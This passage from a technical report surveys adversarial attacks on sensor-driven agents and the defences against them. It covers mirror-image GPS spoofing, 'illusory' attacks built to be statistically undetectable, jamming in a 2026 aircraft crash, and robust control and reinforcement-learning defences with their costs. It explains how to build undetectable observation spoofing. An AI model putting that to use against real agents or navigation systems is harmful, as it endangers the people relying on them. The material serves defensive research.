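A spoofer who replaces the readings entirely can do better still. It can report the mirror image of the drifting vehicle's position, so that 5 to the right of the start becomes 5 to the left. The vehicle is equally likely to drift either way, so the false readings have exactly the same probabilities as true ones, and no test on the readings can reveal the spoofing. The filter tracks the mirror image without unusual residuals, and after ten minutes its error is typically about 49.

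Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied such attacks on learned policies. They measure an attack's visibility by the relative entropy between the distributions of whole observation and action sequences with and without the attack. In a perfect illusory attack, this is zero, so every sequence is equally probable whether or not the agent is under attack. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the agent's estimate of the probability of an attack never moves from its prior. Any test on these sequences raises the alarm equally often with and without an attack.

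Their smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and the agent has to choose an action that suits the state. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces that to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state two thirds of the time instead of one third. An agent that started with even odds that this attacker was present would, on average, reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 20 games. In the perfect attack, the attacker misreports the rarer state every time and the common one half the time. The agent then sees each state as often as it would without an attack, and earns 1/6 on average.

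Over many steps, each false reading has to fit the earlier readings and the agent's actions, or an agent with memory could notice the contradiction, as it could in Atari Freeway. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker therefore picks a false starting point, often using a symmetry of the task, and simulates how the world would have responded to each action from there. The agent sees this realistic simulation while its actions affect the real environment.

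The researchers also trained attackers whose illusory attacks could be slightly detectable, and tested them on four simulated control tasks against an agent with a learned anomaly detector. They set the detector to raise a false alarm in 3% of cases. It caught nearly all ordinary attacks but rarely caught illusory ones. Ordinary attacks did more damage when the agent wasn't checking for attacks, but almost none once the researchers counted detected attacks as failed. Ten volunteers who watched short videos also spotted the ordinary attacks, but called the illusory ones suspicious about as often as normal footage. Ten people are too few to show that humans can't tell the difference.

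Later papers have extended the idea. *CIVA* (2026) includes a version of the illusory attack as a comparison method for agents that plan from camera images. It measures stealth by how close a false image is to the one a model predicts. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) moves the deception into training, where an attacker who shuffles the state labels can make the agent learn the wrong dynamics.

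The impossibility result covers only the observations the attacker controls. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the agent can't see its true reward while it operates. An agent that learned afterwards whether its deliveries had arrived would soon notice something was wrong, and one sensor out of the attacker's reach could reveal the problem immediately. This is why Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware as well as building better detectors.

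Also, not every attacker can hide perfectly. A jammer can block more readings but can't restore those that failed naturally, so it always raises the failure rate.

### Learning against an attacker who adapts

So far the attacker has followed a fixed plan. If the truck learns from its losses and starts turning right when it has no fix, the jammer can move to the other junction. If they keep adapting to each other for long enough, the log will show equally many missing fixes at both junctions, just as the random-failure model predicts, even though the truck has guessed wrong nearly every time. The failures change with the truck's policy, but the average doesn't show this.

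An agent in this position needs to learn how the attacker responds to it. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) proves that it sometimes can. The usual measure of regret is how much better another policy would have done against the attacks that actually occurred. This is misleading here because the truck would have faced different attacks if it had turned right. Policy regret instead compares the agent's total return with what the best fixed policy would have earned against the attacker's response to that policy.

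Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data so far, each describing both the world and how the attacker responds. It picks the model with the highest achievable return and follows the best policy for that model for a stretch of episodes, so that the attacker's response can settle. It abandons the policy early if the data refute the model, and Arora shows that the algorithm needs this test. The test checks only whether the agent's current model is wrong, not specifically whether there is an attacker.

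Over T episodes, the policy regret grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√T. Halving it takes four times as many episodes. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general, even against an opponent who never adapts.

The guarantee requires that the attacker respond only to the agent's recent policies, although Arora also covers a longer memory that fades. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who behaves well for years and then strikes. It also requires that observations reveal differences between possible worlds within a few steps, whatever the attacker does, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can jam every reading.

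The last requirement is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy may cause only a small change in the attacker's response. The truck's worst-case jammer violates it. If the truck turns left 51% of the time without a fix, the best place to jam is the right-turn junction, but at 49% it is the other junction. The theorem suits opponents who adjust gradually or imperfectly, against whom an agent may learn to do better than the game value. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that knows the rules of the game can solve for the best guarantee in advance and has nothing to learn, but an agent that doesn't know the rules can neither solve for that guarantee nor rely on the theorem.

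Measuring performance by regret also means allowing some failures while the agent learns. That may be acceptable for a delivery company with thousands of trips, but not for an aircraft.

### A lost signal over New Mexico

The medevac crash mentioned at the start of this report shows what pilots can find out in a few minutes. The Beech C90 crashed at 12:15 a.m. on 14 May 2026, killing all four people on board, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026), a summary by the British flight safety group UKFSC, adds that the night was very dark and that the crew reported losing GPS shortly after take-off.

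A blank display alone doesn't show whether the receiver has broken or something outside is blocking it. Three other planes in the area reported GPS trouble at about the same time as the medical plane, according to NTSB findings described in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). If each receiver had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself that night, the chance of these four receivers all failing independently would be one in a trillion, so a shared cause was far more likely.

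The aviation authorities had also announced the jamming in advance, but *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* (2026), from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that it is unclear whether the crew knew. The air traffic controller asked the military to stop, and it did. When the pilots said they could see the airport and would land visually, the controller allowed the jamming to resume. AOPA puts the pilots' message at 12:10 a.m., five minutes before the crash.

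The crew knew GPS had failed and had switched to other means of navigation, so failure to detect the problem doesn't explain the crash. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause. But knowing who was responsible mattered, because a military range, unlike an attacker, will stop jamming on request.

The range also had a reason to prefer jamming, which leaves pilots with no GPS reading rather than a false one. Some of its tests involve false GPS signals, and the Army placed jammers around the perimeter to drown these out before they could mislead civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026).

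After the crash, the US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) told crews who suspect interference to check their position against other instruments and visual cues, and to switch to backup navigation. Its advice is the same for all the possible causes it lists, which include illegal devices, faulty equipment and solar flares. The authorities are responsible for finding the source, but the GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

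### The price of suspicion

The Department of the Interior also notes that malicious jamming and spoofing are rare in the continental United States. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose a detector, like the one in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, catches every attack and raises a false alarm on 3% of normal trips. If one trip in 1,000 is under attack, it will raise about 30 false alarms for every real one.

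How much this matters depends on the agent's response. The truck can switch from the direct road, which is worth 0.95 without a jammer and 0.5 with one, to the landmark road, which is worth 0.8. Switching is better once the probability of a permanent jammer exceeds one third. If the truck initially puts that probability at 1 in 1,000, three missing fixes in a row are enough to raise it above one third.

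An attacker who knows this rule can exploit it. Three jams directly prevent at most three deliveries, but if the truck then avoids the direct road for 1,000 trips, it loses about 150, almost all because of its own precaution. Discarding a sensor can also make an agent more vulnerable to another attack. With three position sensors, it can outvote a spoofed one. But if a false alarm leads it to drop a good sensor and the attacker then spoofs one of the other two, it can't tell which to believe.

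The truck can limit the damage by leaving its receiver on while it takes the landmark road. A single fix rules out a permanent jammer, so the truck can return to the direct road, and the attacker has to keep jamming to keep it away. A cleverer attacker would jam the receiver only on the direct road. To recognise that pattern, the truck needs a hypothesis in which the jamming depends on the road it chooses.

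## What does protection against the worst case cost, and does robust training deliver it?

An agent can protect itself without detecting an attack if it follows one policy that does reasonably well with or without an attacker. When nobody attacks, this policy may do worse than an unprotected agent's policy. In the examples below, that loss ranges from nothing to more than an unprotected agent would lose to an attack.

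### The price in linear control

For linear systems, engineers can calculate the price. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, let random noise and an adversary's disturbance δ act on the same system. They define three costs for a controller, each a long-run average of the penalty |z|² per step:

- The nominal cost is the expected penalty with random noise and no adversary. LQG control minimises it.
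- The robust cost is the highest penalty an adversary can cause without any noise, if |δ|² averages at most ε. H-infinity control minimises it.
- The adversarial cost is the expected penalty when noise and adversary act together. The adversary has the same budget ε and knows the noise so far, but not the noise to come.

If the controller observes the state, the design that minimises the adversarial cost has the same form as an H-infinity controller. Its γ depends on the adversary's budget and the noise, and decreases as the budget grows. This protection raises the nominal cost above that of LQG.

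The one-dimensional system from the section on control theory, with a, b, Q and R all equal to 1, shows how the price behaves:

| Design | Control gain | Nominal cost | Worst ratio of penalty to disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| γ² = 4 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| γ² close to 2 | close to 1 | close to 2 | close to 2 |

The middle design achieves more than half of the possible improvement in the worst ratio for about a seventh of the full price. The first bit of protection is cheap because LQG already minimises the nominal cost, so a small change in the gain k raises that cost only by the square of the change:

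extra nominal cost = (variance of the state) × (R + b²S) × (k − k_LQG)²

As γ grows, the change in gain shrinks roughly as 1/γ², and the price therefore shrinks as 1/γ⁴. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds with this rate for systems of any size, provided γ is large enough:

c₁ σ²η² / γ⁴ ≤ extra nominal cost ≤ c₂ σ² / (νγ⁴)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and c₁ and c₂ depend on other properties of the system. The number ν measures how well the control can push the state in the direction where the control has the least effect. The number η measures how far disturbances can push the state while the LQG controller is running.

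Poor controllability (a small ν) can make protection raise the nominal cost considerably, because the controller needs much larger inputs to cancel a worst-case disturbance and then responds just as strongly to ordinary noise. In the one-dimensional system, a design with γ² = 8 has a nominal cost 0.7% above LQG's. If each unit of control moves the state only half as far, the same γ² raises the nominal cost by 12.6%.

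Observability plays the same role in predicting the state. Lee and colleagues derive similar bounds, in which the performance lost to protection can grow when the readings reveal little about part of the state. In their one-dimensional example, the lower bound was close to the true loss, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. The bounds therefore help a designer see what increases the loss, but not estimate its size.

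They also studied a cart that balances a pole while a camera watches a single point on the pole. The camera provides less information when that point is lower. In calculations for a linear approximation of the pole, lowering the point made the trade-off between nominal and adversarial cost more severe.

In simulations of the real, nonlinear pole, however, the robust controller had a clearly lower cost than LQG at all three points tested, even though the only disturbance was random noise. Its advantage grew as the point moved down. LQG is optimal only for the linear approximation, and the robust design handled the error in that approximation better. The simulations included no attacker, so they provide evidence about model error but don't show how either controller would perform under spoofing.

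### When the attacker reaches only the sensors

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study an attacker who can change the readings but not the state. The estimator multiplies the list of readings y by a matrix L. The attacker sees everything, including the noise, and then adds an error of length at most ε. The attack raises the mean squared error by at least

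2ε E|Lᵀ(x − Ly)| + ε²λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL. Replacing λ with the largest eigenvalue gives an upper limit. The first term arises because the attacker can push the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong, and the second is the effect of the false reading by itself. Both grow with L. If the readings barely differ between one state and another, the estimator needs a large L to tell them apart, and it then amplifies the attack too.

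With a single state and a single reading, the two limits coincide and give an exact answer. Suppose the state and the sensor noise both have variance 1 and the attacker can shift the reading by 0.5. The best estimator for readings that haven't been attacked has L = 0.5, with a squared error of 0.50 without an attack and 0.84 with one. The best estimator under attack has L = 0.34, with errors of 0.55 and 0.78. It raises the error by 0.05 without an attack and lowers it by 0.06 under one, so it is worth using only if attacks are common.

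This estimator gives the sensor less weight than the ordinary one does. The H-infinity filter in the earlier section gave its sensor more weight, because its opponent could also push the vehicle. Robust design can therefore raise or lower the weight on a sensor, depending on where the designer expects the attack.

### Making a network's actions steadier

In their 2020 paper on SA-MDPs, Zhang and colleagues found that attacking a neural policy's sensor readings during training often fails to protect it. When they attacked the simulated robot Hopper's readings in half of its training steps, its return on clean readings fell from 3,168 to 174.

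They proposed a penalty instead. For each state s that the agent visits, training searches the allowed readings B(s) for the one that changes the agent's actions most, and adds a penalty for that change:

penalty = κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D measures the distance between two probability distributions over actions, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier bound on the loss from an attack motivates the penalty, but that bound is so loose that the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

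Finding ŝ, the worst allowed reading, is difficult. One option is a gradient search with added noise, which may miss it. The other is to calculate an upper limit on how far any allowed reading could move the network's output, and penalise that limit. For networks that play Atari games by picking the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty makes false readings less likely to change which action is picked.

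In some tasks, the penalty protected very well against attacks without lowering performance on clean readings. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, ordinary training gave a return of 5,271 on clean readings and 884 under the strongest attack. With the penalty, the returns were 6,624 and 6,074. In the Atari game Pong, attacks cut an ordinary network's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21, while a network trained with the penalty scored 21 in both cases. The attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 255, which hides almost nothing from a player. The penalty in Pong therefore had to make the network less sensitive to tiny changes in its input, but didn't have to supply a better model of the attacker.

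The penalty can substantially reduce performance when similar readings call for different actions, because it discourages the agent from telling them apart. In a later comparison, it roughly halved the clean return on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

### Training against a learned attacker

That comparison comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They point out that a policy can be vulnerable even without a brittle network. In their example, an agent on a small grid looks up the best action for each cell in a table. An attacker who shifts the agent's reported position by one cell can repeatedly lead it into traps. A standard POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the harm from that fixed attack, but the attacker could then change plans.

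For larger problems, they alternate between two learners. They train an attacker whose reward is the agent's loss, then hold it fixed while the agent trains, and repeat. They also give the agent memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM. The table shows returns on clean readings, followed by returns under the strongest attack they found:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Action penalty | Learned attacker and memory | All three |
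|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining all three gave the best attacked return on every robot. Clean returns ranged from 4% above those of ordinary training to 14% below. The attacked returns were 28% to 44% below what ordinary training achieved without an attack. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, but nobody can compute the game value for problems of this size.

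Control theory predicts that memory should help a policy that trains against an attacker. The studies in the earlier section left this question open, but the same experiments support the prediction. With ordinary training, memory changed the return under attack only slightly, and lowered it on HalfCheetah. In training against a learned attacker, memory raised the return under attack on all four robots, for example from 2,213 to 3,219 on Walker2d. The evidence isn't strong, because returns varied a lot between episodes and each figure comes from one agent, the median of 21 training runs.

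### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A different approach changes how the agent picks its actions. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, test a method that Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024. The agent keeps a set of possible states, as in the jamming game, but now allows for false readings up to a known limit:

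1. When a reading arrives, the agent removes every state that is too far from it to have produced it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest estimated value over the states that remain.
3. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. It replaces each remaining state with the states that the action could lead to.

The 2024 method also applies this caution during learning, by moving each value estimate towards a target calculated from the worst state in the set. To find out whether the protection comes from acting cautiously or learning cautiously, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a variant that acts cautiously under attack but learns from ordinary targets, based on the true state. They then tested both sets of learned values with the cautious rule and with the ordinary rule, which treats the latest reading as correct.

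One test used a 5 by 5 grid. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a bomb, and gains 10 for reaching gold. A game stops after 1,000 steps. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell.

| Learning targets | Rule for choosing actions | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks in training | Ordinary | 7 | −612 |
| Worst-case | Cautious | −687 | −435 |
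| Worst-case | Ordinary | −15 | −690 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Ordinary | 7 | −564 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Cautious | −732 | −611 |

The fourth row shows that experience of attacks helped little. The attacked returns aren't fully comparable, because the cautious agents faced attackers who could also see the agents' sets of possible states. When the researchers scored every agent by its lowest return across the same 21 attackers and the no-attack case, the cautious rule beat the ordinary one in 90% of 500 runs with worst-case targets and in 76% with ordinary targets. Most of the protection therefore came from the rule, and the worst-case targets contributed less.

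But the cautious agent did worse without an attacker than the ordinary agent did with one. About 70% of its games without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit, whereas the agent at the two doors stalled only when jammed. The cautious agent's set averaged between three and four cells, and with the bomb nearby, it was often too cautious to reach the gold. In more than half of the runs, its return was lowest with no attacker.

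Nearly all of this loss is avoidable. The gold and the bomb lie opposite each other on two edges of the grid, each one cell from a corner. An agent could ignore its sensors and take four steps towards the gold's edge, three along that edge towards the corner nearest the gold, and one back. From any starting cell, it would reach the gold within eight moves without touching the bomb, for a return of at least 3. Full protection on this grid therefore lowers the return by at most about 4 points, while the cautious rule lowers it by nearly 700 and protects much less. The rule evaluates one move at a time and doesn't search for a sequence of moves that works from every cell in the set.

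On a continuous version of the grid, with a second bomb and a barrier, the same rule lowered the return without an attack from 4.1 to 3.7 but raised the return under a learned attacker from −18.1 to 1.3. Memory was essential here too, since an agent that applied the rule to the latest reading alone scored −0.6 without an attack and −28.2 with one.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, the cautious agent lost no performance on clean readings and averaged 420 steps against a learned attacker, compared with 300 for the ordinary agent. Uniform random errors of the same size cut the ordinary agent to 291 steps, so it was again vulnerable to random errors as well as attacks. With the cautious rule added to its network and no retraining, the ordinary agent lasted all 500 steps under random errors.

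In these tests, the rule took between 2 and 34 times as long per decision and used an exact model of how the environment changes. It also depends on a small error limit. In a CartPole test with only two runs, doubling the limit cut the average lowest return from 500 to 140.

### Readings that are honest most of the time

Between assuming chance and assuming a constant attacker, a designer can assume that readings are usually honest. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, use this assumption for delivery drones that must keep apart. Each reading is accurate with probability 1 − R, and with probability R an adversary replaces it with a false one from an allowed set. The agent then maximises a value built from

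r + γ[(1 − R) V(s′) + R · min over ŝ of V(ŝ)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the true next state and ŝ is a false reading. With R = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as R approaches 1 the agent plans almost entirely for the worst allowed reading.

Searching for the worst ŝ at every step would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues approximate it. They calculate how V changes with each number in the reading and shift every number by its full limit in the direction that lowers V. If V is smooth, the error is proportional to the square of the limits.

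In the simulation, drones adjust their speed on two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone broadcasts its own GPS position, so bad signals can corrupt a drone's data about itself and its neighbours at the same time. The false readings can be off by 60 metres along each axis. A near-collision means two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

Without false readings, the robust and ordinary policies were similarly safe. The ordinary policy kept near-collisions close to zero up to R of about 0.25, and the robust policy did so up to about 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode, while the robust policy, trained only on R up to 0.5, had about 5.

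The robust policy's training included a penalty for changing its actions in response to false readings. By itself, this penalty caused many near-collisions even when all readings were clean, so Zongo and colleagues had to add a second penalty that kept the policy close to the original one on clean readings.

They also prove that the loss from false readings is at most γR/(1 − γ) · Q · √(2B), where Q is the largest possible value and B is the average change in the action probabilities, measured by relative entropy. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the limit is about 35 · Q · √(2B). Since no value can change by more than 2Q, the limit is informative only if B is below about 0.0017.

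The attacker in this study is weaker than it sounds. It shows the drone the allowed reading with the lowest value, which is roughly the most alarming one. Zhang and colleagues had already criticised this kind of attack because it considers the value of the false state, not the value of acting on the false reading in the true state. A false alarm may only make a drone slow down, while a reading that hides a real neighbour could cause a collision. A better attacker might therefore cause more near-collisions than the study found.

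The attacker also can't choose when to attack. Each one-second reading is false with probability R, independently of the others, so even with R = 0.35 the chance that ten given consecutive readings are all false is about 3 in 100,000. A real spoofer can capture a receiver and slowly shift its reported position for minutes. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also didn't compare it with a policy trained on random errors, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training on chosen errors was necessary.

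### An opponent who moves only once

The simplest persistent opponent makes one choice before the start. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, studies this case using Battleship. The opponent picks the probabilities of different ship layouts, and the agent then fires until it has sunk every ship. Each shot's result is accurate. Ahuja proves that if the agent may randomise over policies with memory, each side has a best guarantee and the two are equal, as in an ordinary finite game.

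The experiments compare three kinds of training. The usual layouts are drawn uniformly, and the difficult ones spread the ships out. The table shows the average number of shots, so lower is better:

| Training layouts | Usual layouts | Spread-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 90.0 | 100.3 |
| Fixed mixture of usual and shifted layouts | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| Alternating between uniform and spread-out | 93.3 | 84.4 |

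The 100.3 can't be quite right, since Ahuja also gives 100.0 as the average for the worst tenth of those games, but the difference doesn't affect the ranking. The fixed mixture adds 1.3 shots on the usual layouts and saves about 6 on the difficult ones. Alternating adds 3.3 and saves about 16, but that agent was trained on the layouts used in the test, so its result is weak evidence about other layouts. All the trained agents played much worse than the best hand-written programs.

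Ahuja then replaced the fixed layouts with ones chosen by an opponent that learns. In four of nine rounds, the opponent's layouts were easier for the agent than uniform ones. More training seemed to help the opponent, though only one run tested this. Training against a learned attacker protects against the worst case only if the attacker has learned to do serious harm, so a designer needs to check the attacker separately.

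### Is worst-case design too pessimistic?

Lee and colleagues repeat the common objection that H-infinity controllers tend to be overly conservative in practice. An agent may perform worse every day to guard against an attack that never comes, and it may still fail if the real attack lies outside the set it was designed for. Defenders of worst-case design can reply that the designer may limit this set to realistic attacks and, as in the drone study, choose how likely an attack is.

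The scores above allow a rough test of the first part of the objection. If a fraction p of episodes are under attack, a protected policy has the higher average return when

p > (clean loss) / (clean loss + attacked gain)

where the loss and the gain are both relative to ordinary training.

| Protected policy | Clean loss | Attacked gain | Share of attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule, continuous grid | 0.4 | 19.5 | 2% |
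| Ant, all three methods | 328 | 4,637 | 7% |
| HalfCheetah, all three methods | 960 | 5,466 | 15% |
| Battleship, fixed mixture | 1.3 shots | 5.9 shots | 18% |
| HalfCheetah, action penalty only | 3,485 | 3,688 | 49% |
| Cautious rule, 5 by 5 grid | 695 | 177 | 80% |

The objection holds for the last two rows, but the large differences show that pessimism itself isn't the problem. On HalfCheetah, adding a learned attacker and memory to the action penalty cut the clean loss by almost three quarters and improved the attacked return. On Humanoid and in CartPole, protection caused no clean loss, so it would be worth having at any attack rate.

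If only one episode in 1,000 is under attack, however, none of the policies in the table raises average return overall. An owner might still want one if a single failure would be a disaster whose harm the return doesn't fully include. The attack rate also depends on how well systems are protected, because attackers prefer easy targets. A low rate among well-protected systems therefore doesn't show that an unprotected one would rarely be attacked.

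The evidence is mixed on whether protection extends to attacks outside the set it was designed for. The drone policy still helped at corruption rates far above those in its training, and the robust pole controller coped with a modelling error that its design hadn't described exactly. But the cautious rule's design provides no such margin. If a false reading is off by more than the agent's assumed limit, the agent removes the true state from its set of possible states and protects itself against the wrong dangers.

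Good results against known attacks don't guarantee safety against every attack in the set either. The strongest earlier attack left a Walker2d policy trained with the action penalty with a return of 3,668. Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker lowered it to 2,908 under the same limit on the false readings.

Choosing a realistic set of errors is also harder for attacks than for accidents. Zongo and colleagues base their 60-metre limit on position errors measured in cities, where signals bounce off buildings. This limit is sensible for natural errors, but a spoofer doesn't have to stay within it.

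### What a designer has to specify

A robust design must specify which channels the attacker can reach. For the drones, these include any shared source. A spoofer who covers the whole area can falsify the positions of both a drone and its neighbour, so the neighbour's broadcast may not be independent evidence about the traffic.

The attack budget has to be measured by its effect on the task. If an attacker can shift each drone's apparent position by up to 60 metres along one axis, shifting two drones in opposite directions makes their apparent separation along that axis wrong by up to 120 metres. That is enough to hide a near-collision, for which the limit is 100 metres.

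The budget must also specify a time scale. False readings in 35% of seconds could be scattered errors that a drone can ignore, or 35 seconds of steady deception in every 100. Battleship is the extreme case, because one choice lasts for the whole game. A policy trained for one of these patterns has no guarantee against the others.

What an attacker knows can matter as much as its budget. On the 5 by 5 grid, the cautious agent's return was −159 against attackers who saw only the true position, and −435 against attackers who could also see the agent's set of possible states, even though the false readings were no larger.

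Finally, the designer has to decide how much weight to give unnecessary caution. The drone study reports near-collisions and minimum separation but not delivery times, and its reward has no direct penalty for arriving late. A policy that slowed down whenever the traffic looked alarming could score well on both safety measures and still be too slow for a delivery company to use.
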